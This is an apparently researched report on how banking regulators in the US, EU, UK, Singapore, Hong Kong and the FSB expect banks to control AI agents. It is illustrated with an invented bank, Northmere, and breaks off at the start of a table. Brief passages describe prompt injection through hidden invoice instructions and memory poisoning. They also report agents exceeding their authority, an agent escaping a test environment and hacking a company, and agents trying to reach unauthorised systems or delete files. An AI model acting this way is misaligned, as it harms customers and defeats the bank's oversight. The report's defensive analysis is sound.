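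Such a record also helps a bank notice scope drift, where an agent's work gradually moves beyond what the bank approved. An agent approved for internal research may need another review before it starts answering customers. The OCC would let examiners treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. If Northmere's agent refunded $40, the $25 limit would have failed, even if every supervisor agreed with the refund. This standard is sensible because a harmless breach shows that a harmful one is possible. To find such a breach, the bank has to compare the agent's logs with its permissions, as Crowell & Moring recommend.

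**System access and prompt injection.** The OCC treats the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of the bank's "attack surface", the places where an attacker could do damage, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A tool that Northmere's customer-service agent never needs is therefore a security weakness, even if the agent has never misused it. The controls the OCC points to include least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, and limits on how many actions it can take in a given period.

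The OCC's framework identifies prompt injection as a threat, and it is more dangerous when the manipulated agent can see sensitive data or carry out transactions. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains that an attacker may obtain information this way without a conventional network intrusion. Security staff who watch only for break-ins could miss such an attack. The OCC's ways to check controls include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave.

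**Human review.** The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the agent and can intervene. Both need enough information, time and authority to stop a mistake. The framework warns against reducing the role to "a nominal click". An employee who approves 360 payments an hour has an average of ten seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to review it.

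**Shutdown.** Ordinary outage monitoring won't catch an agent that keeps running while doing the wrong thing, as Knight Capital's faulty server did. The OCC's suggestions include kill switches, circuit breakers that stop a system automatically when its activity crosses a threshold, tested fallback processes, and plans to compensate affected customers. Turning off the model may not be enough. If Northmere's payments agent has already scheduled 200 transfers, the payment system will send them unless staff can cancel them too.

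**Agents outside the bank's control.** Vendors may add agents to products the bank uses, and those vendors may depend on AI companies that have no contract with the bank. The National Law Review notes that a bank generally remains accountable for work it outsources. Customers may also send their own agents to the bank. Northmere can't shut those agents down, but it can limit their transactions and revoke their access. According to Crowell & Moring, it is partly unsettled how Regulation E's liability rules apply to a payment that a customer's own agent initiates.

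### The four risk tiers

The framework's main principle is that controls could become stronger as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. The system's technical sophistication matters much less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may present more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

Steptoe lists seven factors in the OCC's method: the consequences of the decision, its reversibility, the customer or financial impact, the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, the explainability of the agent's output, and the agent's provenance (for example, whether the bank or a vendor built it). The OCC gives no formula for combining them and assigns no fixed controls to a tier. The profiles and examples below come from Crowell & Moring's reproduction of the tiers.

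| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly with full or partial autonomy; hard to reverse; high customer or financial impact | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, releasing fraud holds, market access |
| 2: High | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions while people monitor it; moderate to high impact | Assisted underwriting, messages to customers that an agent initiates, decisions on money-laundering alerts, code that changes access to data |
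| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions that a person must approve; reversible; limited data sensitivity | Summaries for credit memos, research |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action; no exposure to customer or financial data; fully under human control | General staff questions, internal productivity tools |

Northmere's payments agent fits Tier 2 best, assuming that staff monitor its transfers and can stop them. It acts directly, but its impact is moderate and its actions are easy to reverse. On its own, it can move money only between a customer's own accounts. Northmere can usually reverse such a transfer, though a mistake might leave the customer's current account short on the day a bill is due. The OCC lists autonomous payments in Tier 1, but this agent can only propose payments to other people and businesses, and someone must approve each one.

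If Northmere then let the agent send up to $500 to any saved payee without approval, the model would be the same, but the agent would be making payments that the bank might be unable to recover. It would naturally belong in Tier 1. A bank that reviewed an agent's tier only when the model changed would miss this change.

The compliance agent recommends whether to close alerts, and an investigator decides. Tier 2 fits this agent better than Tier 3, which includes decision support but assumes limited data sensitivity. The agent reads identity documents and past suspicious activity reports, and its recommendations are likely to carry a lot of weight because investigators may not often disagree with a tidy file that already has a conclusion. The OCC also lists decisions on money-laundering alerts in Tier 2. If Northmere allowed the agent to release held payments, the agent would probably move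 up to Tier 1.

Reasonable examiners could disagree about either placement. This matters less than it would under a binding scheme, because no specific duty depends on the tier. The reasoning is still useful to a bank that has fifty proposed agents and can test only ten thoroughly.

### The duties that bind banks anyway

The OCC's framework builds on law that applies whether or not a bank uses AI. For example, banks must report suspicious activity and keep those reports secret. Other duties come from standards that the banking agencies issued under section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. Although these standards are called guidelines, an agency can require a bank that fails to meet them to submit a plan for fixing the problem, and can enforce the plan with an order.

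Under the safety and soundness standards, a bank should have internal controls suited to its size and activities, with clear lines of authority and responsibility. The information security standards require a written programme to protect customer information. Each bank must consider controls such as restricted access, dual control and segregation of duties, and adopt those it judges appropriate. The standards don't mention agents, but that would be a weak defence if Northmere gave an agent access to every customer's file.

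Banks must also notify their federal regulator of certain serious computer-security incidents within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. The rule covers actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or information, if the harm is serious enough to disrupt important operations. An agent that corrupted thousands of account records could trigger this requirement even if no attacker was involved.

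State supervisors have their own guidance. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued an AI framework for state examiners in September 2026. In May, New York's Department of Financial Services published an AI advisory that, according to Crowell & Moring, suggests extra testing and human oversight of AI-generated code before a firm uses it.

### Brokerages

FINRA discussed agents before the OCC did. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended. Their multi-step reasoning can make results hard to trace, and they may store or disclose sensitive data. General-purpose agents may also lack the industry knowledge needed for complex tasks. FINRA adds that a badly designed reward, the signal a system is trained to maximise, could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors or markets.

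FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems and data, where to require human review, how to log agents' actions and how to restrict their behaviour. For generative AI more broadly, it describes practices such as storing prompts and outputs, and recording which model version the firm used. These are suggestions rather than rules. FINRA discussed agents again in a January 2026 post.

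The binding rules are older and much more demanding. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to maintain a supervisory system, with written procedures, that is reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA's own rules. Under those procedures, a registered principal, meaning a supervisor who has passed the relevant qualification exams, must review the firm's securities transactions and record the review in writing. The review can be risk-based, so a principal need not inspect every trade, but Northmere's brokerage can't make another AI agent the principal.

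FINRA also holds firms responsible for their communications, whether a person or an AI system writes them. If an AI customer-service agent promises an investor a guaranteed return, the firm is responsible for that promise.

SEC recordkeeping rules require brokerages to keep communications relating to their business for at least three years. The record of a customer's order must include its terms, the time of entry and, where applicable, the people responsible for the account and anyone else who entered or accepted the order. Agents that work by impersonation create a problem because the record will name the broker whose login the agent used. It is also unclear whether messages between two agents always count as business communications, but keeping them would be prudent because they may be the only explanation of an order.

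The SEC has no equivalent of the OCC's framework. In 2023 it proposed rules on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology, but it withdrew them in June 2025. Its existing rules on records and market access still apply.

### Does this approach leave gaps?

One complaint about the April guidance is that it may leave nobody responsible for a particular agent. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could immediately name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes, "not the committee, not the function, the human". Responsibility can easily become unclear when several departments are involved with an agent. At Northmere, the technology team might run the compliance agent, a vendor might supply its model and the head of financial crime might rely on its work.

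The OCC's November framework suggests that banks identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, and keep an inventory linking each owner to the agent's permissions. Banks don't have to follow this suggestion, but brokerages have firmer duties. Their chief executives must certify the market access controls, and FINRA requires the people primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy in equities to register as securities traders. If Northmere's trading agent falls under that rule, the brokerage will need to know who those people are.

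Dependencies between agents are a harder problem. Roval AI, a vendor with a commercial interest in the issue, lists them among the things SR 26-2 does not address, along with tool use and autonomous action. The OCC has since included interdependencies among the factors that may affect an agent's risk, but its tiers still classify one use of AI at a time. A mistake in how Northmere's orchestrator divides a job could affect all four of the other agents, but the orchestrator could look like a low-risk scheduling tool because it reads no customer files and sends no payments. An examiner can raise this under the framework, though the published tiers offer little help in deciding how serious it is.

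Spreading agents' failures across existing risk categories also carries a risk. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes how the market and regulators once treated all AAA-rated debt as similarly safe, even though some of it was complex securities built from risky mortgages. By analogy, a bank that records an agent's error as "operational risk", the same category as flood damage to a branch, may miss that six departments depend on the same model. The bank could create a separate risk category or label AI-related losses within its existing ones.

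Supporters of technology-neutral supervision think the existing approach is basically sound. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* presents the OCC's aim as judging the risk of each application instead of restricting a tool just because it is new or sophisticated.

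The case for basing rules on what a system can do, rather than on its technology, is fairly strong. A rule aimed at advanced models could burden a harmless drafting assistant but not cover a crude program that can empty an account. It might also be out of date within a year. The market access rule doesn't mention language models, but it would apply to an agent's orders just as it applied to Knight's router. The April guidance excluded a technology by name, which created an odd boundary between a statistical model that scores an alert and an agent that recommends closing it.

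Weak enforcement seems to be the bigger gap, and technology neutrality doesn't require it. Suppose an OCC examiner finds that Northmere's customer-service agent can read every customer's file, although its tools are supposed to return only one. Nobody has exploited the flaw. The examiner can raise the concern informally, but an MRA would need a legal violation, perhaps of the information security standards, or evidence that the practice meets the financial-risk criteria. Crowell & Moring points out that those criteria can justify action before a loss occurs, but the possibility of a future violation cannot.

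Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has urged the agencies to drop the tighter limits on examiners. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports her warning that the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-related threats. Tighter limits can have benefits, such as keeping examiners from spending time on missing paperwork. But excessive access usually doesn't show up in a bank's losses until someone uses it, so examiners would ideally be able to make a bank fix it early.

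## What international, European, British and Asian authorities expect

Like the US agencies, authorities in Singapore, Britain and Hong Kong rely mostly on guidance for AI agents, backed by older laws that don't mention such agents. The European Union has detailed, binding rules on who may access a bank's systems, but it wrote them mainly with human users in mind. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) addresses its advice to all banks but has no power over them.

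Suppose Northmere has a subsidiary in each of these places, and a customer asks the bank's customer-service agent to pay a builder $2,000. The orchestrator passes the job to the payments agent, which prepares the payment for the customer to approve. A supervisor might ask whose identity the payments agent used and whether it could have sent the money without the customer's approval. If the money went to the wrong builder, the supervisor would also ask who at the bank was responsible.

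### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, mainly from the G20 economies. On 15 October 2026 it published the final version of twelve practices for adopting AI responsibly. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists them all. Four apply to the whole organisation and cover the board's strategy, accountability, risk management and the ability to adapt as AI changes. The other eight apply to each use of AI and cover risk assessment, choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and outside suppliers.

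The practices are not binding. In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board called them a "menu" and said that following them does not excuse a firm from local law. A small bank with a low-risk use of AI may need only some of them.

The FSB's draft sound practices may still influence supervisors. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, predicts that they will. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked the FSB to keep the practices principles-based and not to turn them or the accompanying case studies into prescriptive requirements. Its concern is understandable because the officials who led the work also supervise banks. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve chairs the responsible committee, and Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore led its work on AI.

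The June draft was fairly specific about what agents may access. It proposed:

- an individual identifier for each agent;
- least privilege for agents and any sub-agents they call;
- limits on agents' direct access to payment systems;
- monitoring of agents' tool use for scope creep, another name for scope drift.

For the builder's payment, Northmere's records would have to distinguish the orchestrator from the payments agent. The orchestrator would start the job but have no payment tool. The payments agent could send its request to a separate service that checks the limits, so the agent would never log in to the payment system itself. If the agent began searching for other customers' payees, the monitoring should alert staff.

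Neither CNA nor DIGIT reports that any of the four proposals was dropped from the final version, but neither confirms that all four remain. According to CNA, the FSB said it had strengthened its recommendations on agents, so it probably kept its main limits on their access. A bank that copied the draft's wording into its own policies should check it against the final text.

**Human approval.** The changes from the draft are clearer here. According to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, the draft already proposed human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds. The final version asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. It also describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses.

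A risk-based trigger can catch payments that an amount threshold would miss. A $2,000 payment to a builder the customer has paid every month for a year may be safer than a $400 payment to a payee added ten minutes ago. The FSB leaves the choice of triggers to the bank. Northmere could require approval for payments to new payees, payments above $1,000 and payments it cannot recall.

The draft listed five factors that determine how much oversight an agent needs: materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), an account of the final text by the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, lists the same five, so they seem not to have changed.

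The FSB said it strengthened the recommendations because of feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. CNA adds that recent incidents had worried policymakers, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The final report also describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

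The FSB also dropped its comparison between agents and staff. According to The Standard, the draft said that firms could consider adapting their HR controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", which is milder advice than some later reports suggest. In the final version, the FSB warns that agents don't reason as people do, which suggests that it came to see the comparison as misleading.

HR controls offer some useful ideas. A new clerk has a manager and a job description, and she loses her access when she leaves. An agent should have equivalents of all three. But a probation period is useful only because the clerk is the same person after it ends, whereas an agent may behave differently as soon as a vendor updates its model. The bank might also run 500 copies of the agent, all with the same flaw.

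That flaw may also affect other banks. *Response to Consultation*, by Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stronger financial regulation, describes the draft's list of risks as comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". If forty banks build their payments agents on one model, a faulty update could affect them all on the same day, even if each bank follows all twelve practices. The practices include considering concentration among suppliers, but a bank can't easily tell how many others depend on the same supplier.

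### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and main financial supervisor. Unlike its notices, its guidelines are not binding, and breaching them is not an offence. However, MAS can consider how well a bank follows them when it assesses the bank's risk.

MAS proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and accepted comments until 31 January 2026. The guidelines would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents. Institutions would have 12 months to adapt once MAS issues the final version, which may differ from the proposal. The final guidelines would not have the force of law.

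Under the proposal, a bank would keep an inventory of its AI uses and assess each by its impact, its complexity and the bank's reliance on it. Reliance is especially relevant to agents. If Northmere stopped asking customers to approve payments such as the builder's, it would rely much more on the payments agent, and the proposed controls would become stricter, as they could under the OCC's risk tiers.

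Singapore's most detailed advice on agents comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and updated it in May. The framework is voluntary and applies to every industry. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help people use agents responsibly.

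In its framework, IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department. The records should show whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and the organisation should record the delegation clearly.

This rule would stop Northmere's customer from authorising the payments agent to spend a neighbour's money, but it does not fully determine how much authority one agent should pass to another. The customer may have the right to empty her own savings account, so the orchestrator could receive that right without exceeding hers. The payments agent needs only enough authority to pay one builder $2,000, so Northmere would need to reduce the authority at each handover (attenuation). IMDA acknowledges that identity and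 access systems for agents are still developing.

IMDA also suggests human approval at important checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. It advises organisations to check that this oversight remains effective, because approvers may start trusting the agent too much.

Singapore's binding rules on access are older and more general. MAS notices require banks to protect customer information from unauthorised access, secure administrative accounts, which can change systems, and notify MAS within an hour of discovering a serious technology incident. MAS's non-binding guidelines on technology risk include least privilege, segregation of duties and a "never alone" principle for sensitive functions. The guidelines describe these as principles for granting access to staff. Northmere could reasonably apply them to agents, but a second agent running on the same model would be a weak check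 under the "never alone" principle.

### The European Union

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms in the EU since 17 January 2025. It covers information and communication technology in general, so it applies to new systems such as AI agents. DORA requires firms to limit access to what is needed for legitimate and approved activities, and Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 explains in more detail how to do this.

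A bank must grant access rights on a need-to-know, need-to-use and least-privilege basis. It must also prevent combinations of rights that someone could use to get around its controls. It must limit the use of generic and shared accounts and ensure that it can identify which user performed each action. It must review access rights at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions, and at least once a year for other systems.

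If all five of Northmere's agents used one service account, the bank would struggle to show which one had prepared the builder's payment. If the payments agent could read the bank's money-laundering files, the bank would have to explain why the agent needed them. These problems could breach EU law even if no customer lost money.

The regulation doesn't fully fit agents. It requires a unique identity for each member of staff, and for each employee of a supplier, who accesses the bank's systems, but an agent is neither. The safest approach is to treat each agent as an identifiable user anyway, though the regulation doesn't explicitly require this. It also has no specific rule about how much authority an orchestrator may pass to another agent. The six-month review may also be too slow for agents that gain new tools.

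DORA is stricter about suppliers than many other regimes. A bank that buys technology services remains fully responsible for its obligations and must keep a register of the contracts. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the bank must have a plan for ending the arrangement. Northmere would therefore need to know how it would make payments if the company supplying its agent's model withdrew the service.

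This may be difficult if Northmere buys the agent from a software vendor that buys the model from an AI company, because Northmere's contract is with the vendor. DORA addresses chains of subcontractors, but the bank may have little bargaining power over a company several steps down the chain. European supervisors also directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial system. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the largest cloud providers but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

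The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has stricter rules for uses it classifies as high-risk. In banking, the main one is assessing people's creditworthiness, although the category excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. Trading, routine payments and ordinary customer service are not on the list. The Act's human-oversight duty therefore probably wouldn't apply to any of Northmere's five agents as they stand, but it would apply to the customer-service agent if that agent began deciding who qualified for an overdraft.

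For high-risk systems, the developer must enable people to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The bank using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months. A bank that builds its own credit agent may have both sets of duties.

Banks have longer to prepare for the EU AI Act's high-risk duties than the original Act allowed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already subject to EU safety law. Other duties apply sooner, including the duty to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious.

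EU data protection law already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation to reject a loan could legally count as the decision if staff nearly always follow its recommendations.

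### The United Kingdom

Britain has two main supervisors for large banks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looks after customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, is responsible for banks' safety and soundness. The FCA applies its existing rules to AI and has no new ones, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* supports this technology-neutral approach over new regimes for AI.

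Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes senior managers personally accountable. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and at a large bank one of them is usually responsible for internal operations and technology. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against that manager, but it must show that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

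In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its supplier properly. It found that he had too easily accepted the supplier's assurances that it was ready. A senior manager who accepts a vendor's word that an agent can't exceed its permissions might face similar criticism.

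Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, has said that the regulator will apply the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty to agentic AI, according to *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), a Reuters report in The Star. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm. If Northmere knew that its agent often confused payees with similar names, it would be hard to argue that the next such mistake was unforeseeable.

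The PRA's principles on model risk, in force since May 2024, are also broader than the American guidance of April 2026. Their definition of a model includes qualitative inputs and outputs, so an agent's written recommendation to close a money-laundering alert could qualify. The PRA expects a senior manager to be responsible for the bank's model-risk framework. The principles are supervisory expectations rather than rules, and apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

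None of this specifies how much authority a bank's AI agent may pass to another agent. The FCA's main attempt to look ahead was the Mills Review, which it launched in January 2026 and published in July. The law firm Freshfields (2026) reads much of the review as preparation for a market in which consumers delegate to AI rather than just get help from it. Demand may be fairly modest so far. In a survey that the FCA published with the review, 20% of consumers said they would be likely to use AI that acts autonomously within goals they had set.

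The review's seven recommendations leave the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty unchanged. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects the FCA to clarify how both apply to autonomous AI, and says the FCA will review its regulatory perimeter within three to six months. The perimeter determines which activities need the FCA's authorisation. It could become important if customers start using technology companies' agents to instruct their banks, because a company outside it doesn't have the same duties as Northmere.

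Firms broadly support the FCA's approach but want more detail. TheCityUK, which represents the British financial industry, asked how the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty apply to specific uses of AI, particularly those involving complex supply chains and unregulated technology providers. Some of its members wanted worked examples, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem. Parliament's Treasury Committee was more critical, warning in January 2026 that the authorities' wait-and-see approach could expose consumers to serious harm.

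In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, its contact with firms and its AI testing programmes. It updated the page on 1 December. These examples can help a senior manager work out which steps are reasonable, but they do not create new rules. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026) advises firms not to wait for such guidance before working on accountability, resilience and their contracts.

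### Hong Kong

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) supervises banks, and the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) is the main regulator of securities firms. Both have issued circulars on generative AI that explain what they expect under their existing powers. Ignoring a circular isn't automatically an offence, but the regulator can count this against the firm in an assessment.

In August 2024 the HKMA told banks to keep a person in control of decisions during the early stages of using generative AI with customers. It also expects banks to tell customers when a service uses the technology and, where practicable, to let them opt out. Northmere's customer should therefore be able to ask a human to arrange the builder's payment. In September 2024 the HKMA encouraged AI elsewhere in banking, asking banks to study the feasibility of using it to monitor suspicious activity.

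The SFC's November 2024 circular for firms that use AI language models treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses, and expects a person to review the output before a client receives it. It also holds senior management responsible for the models and covers cyber security and outside suppliers. An agent that explains a share's past performance might need little review, but one that recommends buying the share would need a person to check each recommendation.

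These circulars focus more on what AI tells customers than on what it can do through tools. A reviewer could approve an accurate message even though the agent that produced it had access to thousands of files it didn't need. Neither circular sets out how one agent should pass authority to another.

Other laws partly fill the gap. Banks must have adequate control systems to keep their authorisation, and the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance requires them to take all practicable steps to protect personal data from unauthorised access. Since January 2026, operators that the authorities designate as critical infrastructure, which can include banks, have also had to secure their most important computer systems and report serious incidents within 12 hours. Like DORA, these laws would apply to a failure involving an agent, but they lack DORA's detailed rules for reviewing access rights.

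### How the regimes compare

| Authority | What binds banks | Main expectations for agents | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB | None of the twelve practices | Risk-based triggers for human approval; the draft also proposed identifiers and least privilege for agents | Where to set the triggers; failures that many banks share |
| Singapore | MAS notices on technology risk and cyber security | A separate identity for each agent, recorded delegation, no more authority than the user has (IMDA, voluntary) | How far authority should shrink between agents |
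| EU | DORA; the AI Act's high-risk duties for credit assessment from December 2027 | Least privilege, identifiable users, access reviews every six or twelve months | Whether an agent counts as a user; handovers between agents |
| UK | Senior managers regime, Consumer Duty | A senior manager takes reasonable steps to control the area where the agent works | Which steps are reasonable; agents from unregulated companies |
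| Hong Kong | Laws on banks' controls, personal data and critical infrastructure | Human control of early customer-facing uses; review of investment advice (circulars) | Access to tools; handovers between agents |

These regimes differ mainly in what their binding rules regulate. The EU regulates the access itself, so its supervisors can object to an agent's excessive permissions before anything goes wrong. The UK relies more on a senior manager having a personal reason to fix those permissions. Singapore has the clearest advice on delegation, but IMDA's framework is voluntary. If Northmere's orchestrator gave the payments agent access to the customer's entire savings to pay a $2,000 bill, that would conflict with the aims of all these regimes. But no binding rule in any of them specifies how much authority the orchestrator should have passed on.

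## The case for governing agents through the controls banks already have

Many banks want to govern AI agents with the controls they already use for staff and software. On this view, Northmere needs to give its payments agent an owner, a login and a role, check the agent's access periodically, and remove that access when the job ends. It can do this without a new department or rulebook.

### Why existing controls might be enough

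Banks design their controls on the assumption that some employees will steal, many will make mistakes, and managers often can't tell in advance who will do which. Maker-checker, which requires a second person to approve a transaction, can stop a clerk from sending money to the wrong account whether she is greedy, confused or acting on a forged email. Controls that work regardless of the reason for an action are useful for agents because nobody can reliably explain why a language model did something.

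Keeping all permissions in one place also helps. Suppose Northmere set up an AI committee with its own register of approved agents. If the committee suspended the payments agent, the agent could keep making transfers until someone also disabled its login in the bank's main identity system, because the payment system checks the login rather than the committee's register. The two records would probably stop matching over time. The newer one would also tend to be weaker, since the bank's auditors have years of practice in testing the old one.

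Finally, existing controls keep accountability clear. The head of payments already answers for payments that go wrong. If a separate AI department governed the payments agent, the head of payments and the AI department could blame each other for a mistake.

### Who holds this view

UBS (2026), the Swiss bank, makes the case most plainly in its response to the Financial Stability Board's June draft. It wants banks to govern AI by bringing it into their existing frameworks "rather than by creating parallel AI-specific regimes or rules". GFMA also warned against parallel structures, and argued that rigid expectations for a particular technology would soon be obsolete. In a comment letter to the Board for the American Bankers Association, Miller (2026) asked for the flexibility to use existing frameworks and adapt them where AI brings genuinely new risks. JPMorgan Chase (2026) has found existing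 frameworks the most effective starting point, but is changing them for agents.

These judgements are not independent. UBS says it put much of its effort into helping trade associations write their responses. JPMorgan, the American Bankers Association, and a joint response from the Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers (2026) all list nearly the same controls for agents, often word for word. More than 120 organisations and individuals responded, according to the FSB (2026), but only about a dozen were individual banks. Banks also have an interest in avoiding new rules.

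Supervisors have not gone as far. The OCC tells examiners to classify an agent's mistaken payment as an operational risk, without claiming that a bank's existing operational controls would have prevented it. The Financial Stability Board's June draft called for new controls, according to a Reuters report in The Star. The Asian Banker reported that the draft recommended that banks grant, change and revoke agents' permissions in real time, based on behaviour and context, instead of relying on static access.

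UBS's response shows how easy it is to confuse the two claims. In its covering letter, UBS says that new forms of AI "don't create new risks" but may make existing ones worse. In its answers to the Board's questions, however, it lists prompt injection and memory poisoning (planting false information in what an agent stores) among the distinct risks of these systems. Both statements can be true if new causes lead to familiar losses. A customer loses the same $2,000 whether a clerk misreads an invoice or an agent follows an instruction that a fraudster hid in the invoice. But training clerks to read invoices more carefully wouldn't stop an agent from following the hidden instruction, so existing controls may not work even when the type of loss is familiar.

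### An agent's life at Northmere

Northmere's payments agent shows how a bank might apply its existing controls from launch to retirement.

The agent needs an entry in the bank's inventory before it gets any access. KeyBank (2026), an American regional bank, suggests that inventories could record the owner, materiality, risk rating and lifecycle stage of each AI use. For an agent, Northmere should also record its model version, tools and login, and the other agents that can send it work.

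Banks disagree about how complete an inventory should be. UBS had over 560 live uses of AI in July 2026 and about 900 more in development. The Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers oppose "exhaustive inventories", partly because vendors sometimes add AI to their products without telling customers. This objection is reasonable for a vendor's spelling checker but much less convincing for an agent that can move money, because that agent needs a login and the bank issues the logins. Northmere could start its inventory from its identity system and ask who owns each login. This method could still miss an agent that a vendor adds to an existing product, if the agent uses the product's existing login.

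Since 1 April 2026, UBS has overseen whole AI systems instead of assessing each use separately, so it doesn't have to review the same technology repeatedly. But one system could summarise research for one department and pay suppliers for another, and these uses need very different permissions. UBS accepts that some requirements have to apply to each use, and access requirements should be among them.

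Northmere makes its head of payments operations the agent's accountable owner. JPMorgan describes this kind of ownership as covering the system, its approved use, its controls and the important actions taken through it. The owner therefore needs the power to refuse a change or stop the agent, and enough time to understand what it does.

**Identity.** The agent gets its own login, shared with no person or other agent. The Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers report that some banks already give agents distinct identities and "manage them like human system users", though much of the industry dislikes calling them "synthetic employees". JPMorgan points out that an agent can act in its own right, on behalf of a person, or as a privileged part of a system. When Northmere's agent prepares a customer's payment, it acts on her behalf, so the record should name both.

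**Role.** Northmere should build the agent's role from scratch, adding only the permissions its tasks need. Copying the payments clerk's role would be quickest, but the clerk may also be able to add payees and correct addresses, which the agent should never do.

The agent's owner requests the role, and the manager responsible for the payment system approves or rejects it. The team that built the agent can't approve its own request. The bank records a reason for each permission and sets an expiry date, after which access ends unless someone renews it.

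**Periodic review.** Every few months, the owner receives a list of the agent's permissions and the date it last used each one. The bank removes any permission the agent hasn't used for 90 days unless the owner can explain why it is still necessary. This should be easier than reviewing staff access, because the bank can log all of an agent's tool calls, and staff may object to losing permissions. JPMorgan also suggests looking for agents that query databases they don't need or open more customer records than their work requires.

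**Change of role.** When a clerk moves to another desk, HR records the move and the bank can update her access, but an agent's job can change without any such record. Northmere therefore needs to treat a new tool, a new model version or a major change to the agent's instructions as a change of role, and reapprove the agent's access. GFMA accepts that approval before launch is not enough for systems whose capabilities may change afterwards.

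**Withdrawal.** To retire the agent, Northmere has to disable its login, end its open sessions and stop the orchestrator from sending it work. It also has to cancel any access tokens, which are temporary passes that let a program keep working without logging in again. If the agent received a one-hour token at 10:00 and staff disabled its login at 10:05, the token might still work until 11:00. Staff should check for scheduled payments and keep the agent's logs. Miller notes that shutting down an AI system can disrupt a bank's business, so Northmere also needs another way to provide the service. GFMA asked the Board to consider a case study on retiring AI systems because practices are still maturing.

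### How a table of conflicting duties applies to agents

Banks often enforce segregation of duties with a table of entitlement pairs that no one person may hold. When an employee requests a new entitlement, the identity system compares it with those she already has. If it finds a forbidden pair, it blocks the request unless a senior manager approves an exception, usually with an extra control.

The same software can check an agent's requests. If Northmere had 40 sensitive entitlements, they would form 780 pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2). Staff could decide once which pairs are dangerous, and the identity system could then check each request against their list. The table below illustrates this for the invented bank.

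| Conflicting duties | What one actor could do with both | How Northmere separates them |
|---|---|---|
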